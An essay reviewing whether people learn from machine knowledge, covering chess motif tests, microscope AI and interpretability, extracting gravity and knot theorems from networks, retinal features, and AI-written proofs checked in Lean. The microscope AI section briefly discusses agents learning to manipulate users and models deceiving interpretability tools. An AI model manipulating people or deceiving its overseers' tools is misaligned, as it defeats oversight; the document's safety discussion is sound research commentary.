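A good explanation of a chess move should contain an idea that also applies elsewhere. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, turned this requirement into an automatic test. They chose 100 positions from master games, each with a best move that kept a modest advantage and a weaker move that lost it. For each position, they showed a language model four boards that could follow the best move and four that could follow the weaker one. The model had to propose up to three motifs, each written as a short program that identified a feature present on the first four boards and absent from the others.

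Each motif was then tested on 24 boards that the model had not seen. Eight came from the good move and eight from the weaker one. In the other eight, the player made the good move but later made a mistake and lost the advantage. These boards look much like the good ones, so they expose motifs that depend on an irrelevant detail. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the boards that the model had seen, but it was also true of a board where the player had lost the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

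The eight models did very badly. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent, GPT-5.6-Sol 6.2 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of them, 17.3 percent. Press and Golubev then had the models build a collection of general motifs, keeping those more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and choose their explanations from it. This method, BinProp, raised Fable 5's average to 29.6 percent, the highest in the study.

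Even that score is low, since a program that tossed a coin for each board would average about 35 percent on this scale. The comparison is a little unfair to the motifs, because a motif tends to give the same answer on similar boards and so gets whole groups wrong at once. But it means the typical explanation, even with the better method, fails to identify what makes the move good. The scores do seem meaningful, since collections of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better.

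Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's 59.9 percent of the time, but the range of uncertainty is 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so their preference could be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair of explanations, they agreed only 63 percent of the time. Nobody tested whether either method's explanations improved the players' chess.

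### What people can do after the conversation

In another 2026 study, described by Press and Golubev, Cui and colleagues did ask people to act on explanations. They turned a chess program's analysis into written plans and tested whether people and language models could use them against different replies from the opponent. Varying the replies is a good idea because a player who had memorised only one line would soon not know what to play. But as with the planning flowcharts, success with a written plan in view does not show that the player could manage without it.

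*When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025) reports a study called KITE that came closer to measuring transfer. Its 118 participants talked with a language model about how to solve programming and mathematics problems, then had to produce the solutions without it. They could not go back to the conversation to copy an answer, so they needed to remember at least a workable plan.

Models that did better on standard tests generally left people better able to finish the work, but some models helped much more or much less than their own ability would suggest. The study concludes that developers would have to train models specifically to pass on knowledge. QUEEN's results are consistent with this, since it played better chess than GPT-5.6-Sol but explained it less well.

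KITE does not show whether people can later use what they learned to solve new problems without help. The participants worked alone on the problem they had just discussed with the model, so they could succeed by remembering its plan and filling in the details. That takes some understanding, but perhaps not enough to recognise when the same idea would solve a different problem. Researchers could test this by giving participants a new problem of the same kind a week later and comparing them with people who had spent the same time reading a worked solution.

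## Can interpretability tools turn a trained network into scientific knowledge?

Researchers can look inside a network rather than rely on the model's own explanations, as Schut and colleagues did when they extracted concept vectors from AlphaZero. The same approach might work on networks trained on scientific data. If a network can predict something about an eye or a protein that no scientist can, it may have learned a pattern that nobody has noticed.

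A scientist who finds a pattern in a network can test it on new data without using the network. This is an advantage over the chess study, which counted the grandmasters' answers as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's.

### A model that never acts

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a proposal that Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, calls microscope AI. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model would take no actions in the world. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

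Olah's example is Google Translate. People normally use it to get a translated sentence. A microscope would instead give them access to all the knowledge of languages that the system has learned in order to translate.

The proposal assumes that the network has learned something people don't know, that interpretability tools can read it, that people can use what they read, and that this approach is safer than letting the model act.

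Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) defend the first assumption in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that an AI system that outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific problem probably represents something about the world that people don't yet know. But a network can also do well by exploiting accidental patterns in its data. Researchers found that one network's predictions of low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye were correlated with eye makeup. Another network was more likely to call a chest X-ray abnormal if the image was underexposed. Doctors would learn no medicine from these correlations, which are facts about the data sets.

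Reading a network is also difficult. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Even the first step is unsolved, because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The network may also use a method that no person would think of using. Researchers trained a small network to do modular addition, which works like a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network had learned to use Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and the researchers understood this only in retrospect.

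Olah, who is more optimistic than most, thinks that with enough effort people could translate a whole network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He has also found that stronger image networks tend to have clearer concepts than weaker ones. He expects this to continue until models reach roughly human ability, after which their concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien. If he is right, superhuman systems will be harder to read just where people have the most to learn from them. Hubinger suggests that an overseer with AI assistance could keep interpreting models beyond that point. That might help the overseer check a model for faults, but a person would still have to learn an alien concept before using it unaided.

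### Is a useful network too big to understand?

Steiner (2022), in *Take 1*, argues that people will never understand a powerful network in fine detail. Researchers can work out how an image network detects curves, and perhaps how it combines curves and fur textures into a dog. But a huge number of weak connections also contribute to the network's success. A network is much bigger than any description a person could follow, and it uses most of that size. Steiner therefore expects people to understand the large, obvious processes and miss the many small ones.

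The objection is strongest against the plan to understand a model completely and then build a safe replacement that performs just as well. Scientists seldom need complete understanding or equal performance, because a theory that explains only part of a phenomenon is still valuable. They can discard whatever they cannot understand, as long as the part they keep makes good predictions by itself.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a safety proposal by the researcher known as davidad, depends on a demanding version of this reply, the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that developers could train a model of the world that is both accurate enough to help end the period of greatest danger from AI and fully understandable to a group of people. No individual would need to understand the whole model, just as no individual understands all of existing science. davidad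 calls the hypothesis speculative, partly because existing systems that learn a model of their environment, such as DeepMind's MuZero, do not train that model to be readable.

The reply works better for describing the world than for choosing actions. The rules of Go fit on a page, but the best way to play may depend on more details than any summary could capture. A player who understood most of AlphaGo Zero's reasons could still lose every game because of the ones they didn't understand. So people might learn good science from networks without learning to play at a superhuman level.

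How much the discarded detail matters also depends on the subject. A short description may leave out most of what the network has learned if the data depend on thousands of weak influences. If a short law produces the data, though, most of the missing detail may be the network's mistakes. The cases below include an example of each.

### Is reading safer than acting?

The safety argument for microscope AI is that a model trained only to predict data can do its task without influencing people. An agent has to consider the consequences of its actions, so it could learn to manipulate its users if that helped it succeed. It is still an open question whether every way of training a powerful predictor avoids this danger.

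However, people or machines must eventually act on the knowledge, and Olah's proposal allows for either. Many of the dangers of agents return if an automated system acts on it, and people can still misread the network or use what they learn to do harm. Hubinger also notes that interpretability tools are more reliable when the model isn't actively trying to deceive them, but people would most need a safe alternative to letting a model act when they suspected it of such deception.

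Microscope AI would probably also be slower and less profitable than an agent. Olah accepts that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive. He puts them last among the four ways he thinks interpretability could help with safety, after catching faults, designing models deliberately and giving feedback on how a model reaches its answers. He hopes the field of machine learning might come to value understanding more. If one group of developers had a large lead and very good tools, it might also be able to rely on microscopes for some time.

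Sharkey and colleagues treat microscope AI as one of several applications of interpretability that still face open problems. They say current methods already allow versions of it and cite the AlphaZero concepts as an example. They think most scientists cannot yet use it because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject being studied, and few people have all three. Their case for using it in science does not depend on the safety argument, since a biologist can learn from a network even if other people are building agents.

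### Getting Newton's law out of a network

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tested whether they could recover the law of gravity from a network trained on data from the solar system. The data gave the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) every 30 minutes from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, without giving it the bodies' masses, and kept the last three years for testing.

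One part of the network calculated the force between two bodies from their positions and from an adjustable number for each body. The rest of the design fixed how the forces produce motion:

acceleration of a body = (sum of the forces on it) / m

where m is the body's adjustable number, which plays the role of its mass. The design also made the force of one body on another equal and opposite to the force in return. These are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the network had only the force law and the masses left to learn.

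The trained network predicted the next acceleration with an average squared relative error of about 0.2 percent, which means a typical error of 4 or 5 percent. Over several months, small errors built up and the predicted orbits drifted from the true ones.

Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They gave the search program 500 examples of what the force part computed and let it combine distances and masses by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. It scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. Out of more than 100 million formulas, the best was

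**F** = −G m₁m₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies, r is its length, and G is a constant that the program also estimated. Because **r** itself has length r, the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law.

The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, so in this case the detail it left out was mostly error. When the researchers replaced the network's force part with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons whose motion could reveal their mass.

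A person can use the result without a computer. Anyone who knows that the force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles can say roughly what would happen to a planet that moved further out. This meets the standard of understanding that Krenn and colleagues borrowed from de Regt and Dieks.

Recovering the formula depended on a lot of earlier physics. Lemos and colleagues say they could do it only because they had built in two of Newton's laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction. They also chose coordinates that made the force easier to learn. Their data helped too, because it came from a law of gravity like the one they were trying to recover. NASA's HORIZONS system computes positions with a gravitational model fitted to observations, whereas Kepler and Newton worked from much rougher measurements.

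### A clue that led to a theorem

Sometimes a network only has to show people where to look. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians had two very different ways of describing a knot. One uses the geometry of the space around the knot, such as the volume of that space. The other uses whole numbers calculated from the way the loop crosses itself, including one called the signature, σ.

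The team trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. Its predictions were much better than chance, which suggested that the signature and the measurements were connected in a way nobody had noticed. To find the connection, the team used attribution, which measures how strongly a small change in each input affects the network's prediction. Three of the measurements mattered far more than the others.

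The mathematicians combined these three into a single quantity, which they named the natural slope, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature. Their first version of the conjecture fitted several large collections of knots, but they then constructed knots that broke it. After adding another geometric quantity, they proved that

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol × inj⁻³

where vol is the volume, inj is the injectivity radius, which measures how tightly the space is pinched, and c is a fixed number.

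The network supplied evidence that a relationship existed and a short list of quantities to examine. Experts then worked out the formula and proved it. Because the theorem has a proof, any mathematician can check and use it, whether or not attribution faithfully explained the network. A person with less knowledge of knots would probably have learned little from the same list.

### What doctors had not noticed in the retina

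Retinal photographs offer a better example of a network with an ability that experts lack. To an eye doctor, the back of a man's eye looks much the same as the back of a woman's. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports a network that identified sex correctly in 86.5 percent of photographs from the same collection as its training data, and in 78.6 percent of photographs from a separate hospital.

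Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to find out what such networks detect. They used three separate sets of images:

1. They trained and tested a network on 4,746 images, then used interpretability tools to see which parts of the eye affected its answers. From this they drew up a long list of possible differences between men and women.
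2. They measured those features in 100 new images and kept the ones that seemed to differ.
3. They tested the survivors on another 400 images, this time correcting for the number of features they were testing.

The third step is necessary because a long list of features will produce some false leads. If researchers test 20 features that have nothing to do with sex, about one will pass the usual threshold of statistical significance by chance.

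Five differences remained. In men, the blood vessels had more branches, more junctions and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was darker.

Delavari and colleagues used the tools to generate ideas and did not claim that the tools explained the network exactly. This was sensible, because a heat map can show that the network relies on the area around the optic disc, but not whether the colour, the shape or the vessels matter. The 400 images test whether men's and women's eyes differ, regardless of what the network was doing, but they do not show that the network used any of the five features.

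The check was careful but not fully independent. The same team carried it out, using images from a hospital that had also supplied some of the training data. The 400 images came from only 297 people, and two eyes from one person are likely to be similar. Based on the published totals, about five people also appear to have had images in both the second and third sets.

One of the five differences was already partly known. Yamashita and colleagues had compared the eyes of men and women using measurements familiar to doctors, without interpreting a network. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises their results, which include differences in colour. Delavari and colleagues point out that the earlier team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the agreement on colour is a useful check from another research group, and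 it shows that researchers could have found at least part of the answer without the network.

### Did the doctors learn?

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the journal version of the study, adds an experiment in which 26 ophthalmologists were taught the five features. Before the training, they did no better than chance at telling men's eyes from women's, and no better than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did significantly better (p < 0.001). This is one of the few studies in which people learned to do something that a network could do but experts could not.

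The reported improvement of 2.63 standard deviations compares the doctors' gain with the spread in scores, so it doesn't show how many eyes they got right. If the doctors all started with nearly the same score, a modest gain could look very large on this scale.

The five features are weak clues. The strongest, the number of junctions between vessels, differed between men and women by 0.299 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a person who counted the junctions perfectly and chose the best cut-off would be right about 56 percent of the time. Combining all five would raise this to about 61 percent if they were unrelated, but three of them describe the same network of vessels, so the true figure is probably lower.

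This leaves much of the networks' accuracy unexplained. Some of it may involve the fovea, the small area responsible for sharp central vision, which none of the five features describes. On the separate hospital's images, the network in the 2021 study was right 85.4 percent of the time for healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent when the fovea was diseased. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind these predictions as elusive. The retina therefore seems closer to Steiner's picture than gravity does, since the features people can name account for only a little of what the network can do.

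Nobody knows whether the named features helped the doctors more than practice alone would have. A comparison group that studied the same photographs, labelled "male" or "female", for the same amount of time could have tested this. *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) found that people without medical training could learn to detect certain patterns of cancer in mammograms at better than chance levels just by seeing the images and being told after each answer whether they were right. The ultra-strong criterion requires a lesson taken from the machine to help people more than this kind of practice does.

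Delavari and colleagues chose the task of identifying a patient's sex from a photograph as a proof of concept because the labels are plentiful and certain, although doctors don't need to do it. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) applies the idea to eyes damaged by diabetes, where differences between men and women could improve diagnosis.

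A new sign of disease would need far more testing than these five features have received. According to *Deep-learning-based clustering of OCT images for biomarker discovery in age-related macular degeneration* (2024), doctors require a sign to predict the disease, be reliably measurable by other people, and be useful in practice. The study concerns macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. Two decades after doctors began to grade the disease by drusen, small deposits under the retina, they had not fully established any new sign of its early stage.

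### Naming what a network sees in a face

A network can reveal a difference that people then have to name themselves. Sharkey and colleagues give several examples, including *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a 2024 paper by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network on police photographs of arrested people and judges' decisions about whether to hold each person in jail before trial. The photographs helped predict the decisions, and familiar factors such as age, race and attractiveness did not fully explain why.

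The researchers then used a second network to generate realistic faces and gradually alter each one so that the first network rated the person more or less likely to be jailed. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. People said the faces with a lower predicted risk of jail looked better groomed. When the researchers repeated the procedure to look for another difference, people described a fuller or heavier face.

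Other people then rated real photographs for these qualities without seeing the network's predictions. Their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions, even when the researchers controlled for the familiar factors. As with the retina, this step tests the idea against data that do not depend on the interpretation of the network.

The method addresses a weakness of heat maps, which show which part of an image a network uses but not what about that part matters. It also depends on people's ability to notice and name differences between faces, so it may work less well for images of cells or proteins, where only a specialist could name the differences and some have no name.

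The result does not show why judges decide as they do. A well-groomed defendant may have a steadier home or may have been sober when arrested, and a judge could be responding to those things rather than to the face. To show that appearance itself matters, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the case the same.

### What biological models have revealed so far

Researchers have recently begun to apply similar tools to large models trained on protein and DNA sequences. These models learn by predicting missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, much as language models do with words. Their training data contains far more sequences than any biologist could read.

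In *InterPLM*, first released in 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of a protein model into thousands of features. Many matched what biologists had already labelled, such as binding sites and recurring structural patterns. When a feature responds to a protein without the expected label, either the feature is unreliable or the database is incomplete. In one such case, a second database confirmed that the protein contained the pattern, so the model had helped to fill a gap in the first database, although biologists already knew the pattern.

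The Arc Institute and its partners reported similar results for Evo 2, a DNA model they released in 2025. Some of its features marked the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that do not. Another responded both to virus DNA that had become part of a bacterium's genome and to the short pieces of virus DNA that bacteria store as a defence against later infection. The model had not been given labels for any of this, so these results are good evidence that such models learn real biology. But all of this biology was in M ∩ H, the part of the machine's knowledge that people already share.

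Some researchers also claim new findings. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which researchers analysed an image network and found previously unknown features of immune cell shape that predict which proteins the cells produce. Such a finding is more convincing when another laboratory measures the same features in its own cells. Biologists also want to know whether changing the shape changes the proteins, or the reverse, because both could result from something else.

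### When nobody knows the answer

Recovering a known law shows that a method can work, and it is a natural first test because researchers can check the result. But knowing the law also makes the task easier, in ways that are hard to see afterwards. Lemos and colleagues knew that the force should depend on distance and mass. If the search had returned a strange formula, they would have known to change the settings and try again. Researchers who got a strange formula while looking for a new law would not know whether the formula, the network or their expectations were wrong.

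Another study of gravity shows how prior knowledge can enter at the last step. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network learned to describe a body moving under gravity with its own internal variables. The researchers found that these matched combinations of the distance, r, and the speed at which the distance changes, dr/dt, roughly in the form

internal variable = a·r + b·(dr/dt) + constant

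where a and b are fixed numbers. A mixture of a distance and a speed is a perfectly good way to keep track of the motion, but it is not one that physicists would normally choose. The researchers could interpret it because they already had distance and speed to compare it with. If a network's variables were mixtures of quantities that nobody had defined, the same comparison would fail, or would find only the familiar part.

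A fairer test would hide the answer from the people interpreting the network. One team could invent a law, generate data from it and train a network on that data. A second team could try to recover the law using only the network and the usual tools, after deciding in advance when to stop searching and how to choose a formula. A third team could try to recover the law from the data alone. Comparing the second and third teams' results would show whether interpreting the network adds anything.

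## What do mathematicians learn from proofs and programs found by machines?

A mathematical proof shows that a claim is true, and a good one also shows why. The proof of the knot theorem inspired by DeepMind's network did both, because mathematicians wrote it and worked out the formula themselves. AI systems now write whole proofs, and a computer can verify them before anyone has followed the argument. Mathematicians can then be sure of a result without learning anything from it that they could use elsewhere.

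### A proof nobody could check by hand

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. For each arrangement, the computer confirmed that any map that contains it and needs five colours can be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

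The computer used to prove the four color theorem ran for over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were trusting something closer to an experiment than to a proof. Others replied that mathematicians already trusted long hand calculations that few people had checked.

Later work settled most doubts about correctness. Four mathematicians published a simpler version with 633 arrangements in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a proof that a computer had checked in full, including the parts people had written. But this work did not address the complaint of the mathematician Paul Halmos, who felt he had learned little from the original proof because it relied on an oracle. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that the controversy had reflected a desire to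 understand the theorem more than any doubt that it was true.

### What Lean certifies

Gonthier used a proof assistant called Coq. Most of the recent AI work uses another, Lean. A person or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean expands the proof into basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and that the proof does not use extra axioms or the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap.

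Writing formal proofs used to be slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could formalise the proof in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long that no single person had fully understood.

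A Lean certificate applies to the formal proof, which may differ from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but anyone who took the certificate as approval of the written proof would have learned a false factorisation.

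### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an unreleased model had proved that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and the proof came 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

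Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the AI's result was correct, largely because of the proof assistant Lean, but had learned little from the 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement criticising AI companies' "misaligned goals" in mathematics, said it was very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that it does not explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how an idea in one place is used in another. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

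Bastounis and colleagues then found that the Lean proof does not match the manuscript. In one lemma, the manuscript controls a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the closest Lean results are weaker because they need five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So a mathematician studying the manuscript has to check its argument in the usual way.

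### Rewriting the proof and using it

Some mathematicians have started the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano called for. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) explain how OpenAI's proof constructs the main flow. They add a simpler linear model of the vortex's inner core to explain the choices made there. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covers the small oscillations that cancel the remaining error. Part I alone runs to at least 179 pages, longer than OpenAI's manuscript.

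In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved a new result about flows with two features taken from OpenAI's construction. The flow, averaged around the axis, speeds up at different rates in different directions, and the shrinking core of the vortex is perfectly symmetric about the axis. They asked whether such a flow could still break down if the outside force were analytic, meaning that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere.

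OpenAI's construction cannot work with an analytic force. With such a force, the flow would also be analytic at each moment before the supposed breakdown. If you rotate the flow about its axis and subtract the original, the difference is zero throughout the symmetric core. An analytic function that is zero in a small region is zero everywhere, so the whole flow must be symmetric. Constantin and colleagues show that a symmetric flow with those speed limits stays smooth. A zero force is also analytic, so just removing the force from OpenAI's construction cannot solve the unforced version of the problem.

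Constantin and colleagues are the clearest case of people learning from the Navier–Stokes proof, because they could say what happens when a condition changes, which someone who had only memorised the proof could not do. But much of the insight was their own, since their method built on their earlier work. They also do not claim to have verified OpenAI's construction.

Mathematicians working closely with AI can also put the main idea where readers will find it. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down with no outside force. Their introduction explains the mechanism before the details. They add a series of ever finer waves to the flow, and each wave creates a shear that makes the next one grow. If σ is the strength of that shear and ν measures the older flow's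 effect, the new wave at first grows at a rate of about

√(2ν(σ − ν))

as long as σ is greater than ν. A reader can see at once that a stronger shear gives faster growth. Each wave must also turn to the right angle to drive its successor, and the growth periods must add up to a finite time.

*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) proves a related result about fluids in porous material. The mathematicians report that Anthropic's Claude first produced an overly complicated proof, which they simplified with many ideas of their own.

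### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors. A sign error led to the withdrawals, and more than a dozen other manuscripts had been revised by 8 October, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Lean had certified 300 main results, about 42 percent. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

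Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects mathematicians' views on the 700 AI-generated works of mathematics that OpenAI released. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of a new era.

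Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers was astonished by a new manuscript's claim about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Earlier results had excluded zeros only from a region that keeps getting thinner, whereas the manuscript's claim excludes them from a strip of fixed width. Kontorovich said a person who proved this would win a Fields Medal, but the importance of the result doesn't show whether the proof contains an idea that other people can use.

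Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the best-documented attempt to learn from one of these machine proofs. Bañuelos (2026) recounts in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that GPT-6 Astra found the first proof of a conjecture on 27 September. Kogler and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. OpenAI then published its own proof, and four hours later Kogler posted a paper with his version, which he says is much better.

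### Programs short enough to read

People have had an easier time learning from some machine-written programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for short programs that construct mathematical objects. One problem FunSearch worked on comes from the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest group of cards that contains no set has 20 cards.

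Mathematicians ask how large such a collection, called a cap set, can be when the cards have more features. With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496. FunSearch looked for a larger one in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote a program that considers the cards in order of priority and keeps each one that does not complete a set with two cards already kept.
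2. A language model rewrote only the short function that assigns the priorities.
3. The computer ran the program and counted the cards it kept.
4. The best functions went into the next prompt, and the language model tried to improve them.

FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 cards. The researchers could read the program and simplify it by hand into a recipe that builds the set from four groups of 128 cards. To make one group, the recipe takes the 2⁸ = 256 cards with no feature at its zero value and keeps half of them, based on how many of three pairs of features match.

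They also used FunSearch to study how quickly cap sets grow as the number of features, n, increases. The largest cap set has roughly Cⁿ cards, and mathematicians knew that C was at least 2.2180. FunSearch found a program that raised this bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it divided twelve coordinates into four groups of three, and that rotating the three values within a group left the result unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to objects with this kind of symmetry. With fewer candidates to search, it could reach much larger objects, and the bound rose to 2.2202. For 100 features, raising the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 makes the guaranteed cap set about 10 percent larger.

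The researchers learned something from the program that they could state and reuse. But they had built FunSearch themselves, and they used the symmetry to guide another machine search, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than an outside mathematician using the symmetry in a new proof would be.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic then transformed AlphaEvolve's method into one that needs only rational numbers. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve have since made this kind of search more widely available.

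Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has used an idea from AlphaEvolve in one of his own proofs. He was studying Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point in a space, all the other points on some line through it. The aim is to leave as many points as possible out of the set. In a three-dimensional space with q points along each line, a random construction leaves out about 2q² log q points. Tao's construction in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025) leaves out about 2.44q² log q. He credits AlphaEvolve's output with inspiring it, but the final proofs are entirely human.

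Other results from AlphaEvolve have been less instructive. In eleven dimensions, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Anyone can check the answer, but it is a long list of coordinates and gives a reader little to use on another problem.

### What makes a proof instructive?

Short proofs and programs are easier to study, but length is a poor measure of how much a reader can learn. Lei and Ren lengthened part of OpenAI's proof to make it clearer. Readers also need to know which steps are essential to the argument and whether those steps work on other problems.

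The preprint *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures some of these qualities in Lean proofs. It compares 96 projects from OpenAI's collection with mathlib, Lean's main library, much of it written by people. An intermediate claim makes a proof shorter if the proof uses it several times. In OpenAI's collection, 40 percent of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 percent in mathlib. Aryal also estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of the possible reduction, and mathlib's achieved 73 percent. Among proofs that did not call automated tools, the figures were 55 and 86 percent.

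These figures fit mathematicians' complaints that machine proofs don't show what matters. But mathlib's contributors write for reuse, so ordinary research proofs might score lower. An intermediate claim that a proof uses only once can also help a reader, even though it makes the formal proof longer. And Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof may differ from the argument in the manuscript.

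*Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker designed to keep the written and formal proofs closer together. Each named idea in the written proof should have one definition in the formal proof, and each lemma should have a matching entry. A person still has to compare them. Neither this work nor Lei and Ren's rewriting measured whether readers understood more or could solve a new problem afterwards.

Good explanations also take a lot of expert time. If each of OpenAI's 372 families took two specialists ten days, as Kogler's proof did, the work would take about thirty person-years. Mathematicians could manage that between them, but credit usually goes to whoever publishes a result first. Lei and Ren say their paper makes no original mathematical contribution. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

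## Why can some machine knowledge not be passed on to people?

Mathematicians can rewrite a machine's proof because it contains an argument, however hard to follow. A chess endgame tablebase, by contrast, is a complete list of the positions that can arise when only a few pieces remain on the board, with the correct result of each. A program can play perfectly by looking up its moves in the list, but the list gives no reason for any of them.

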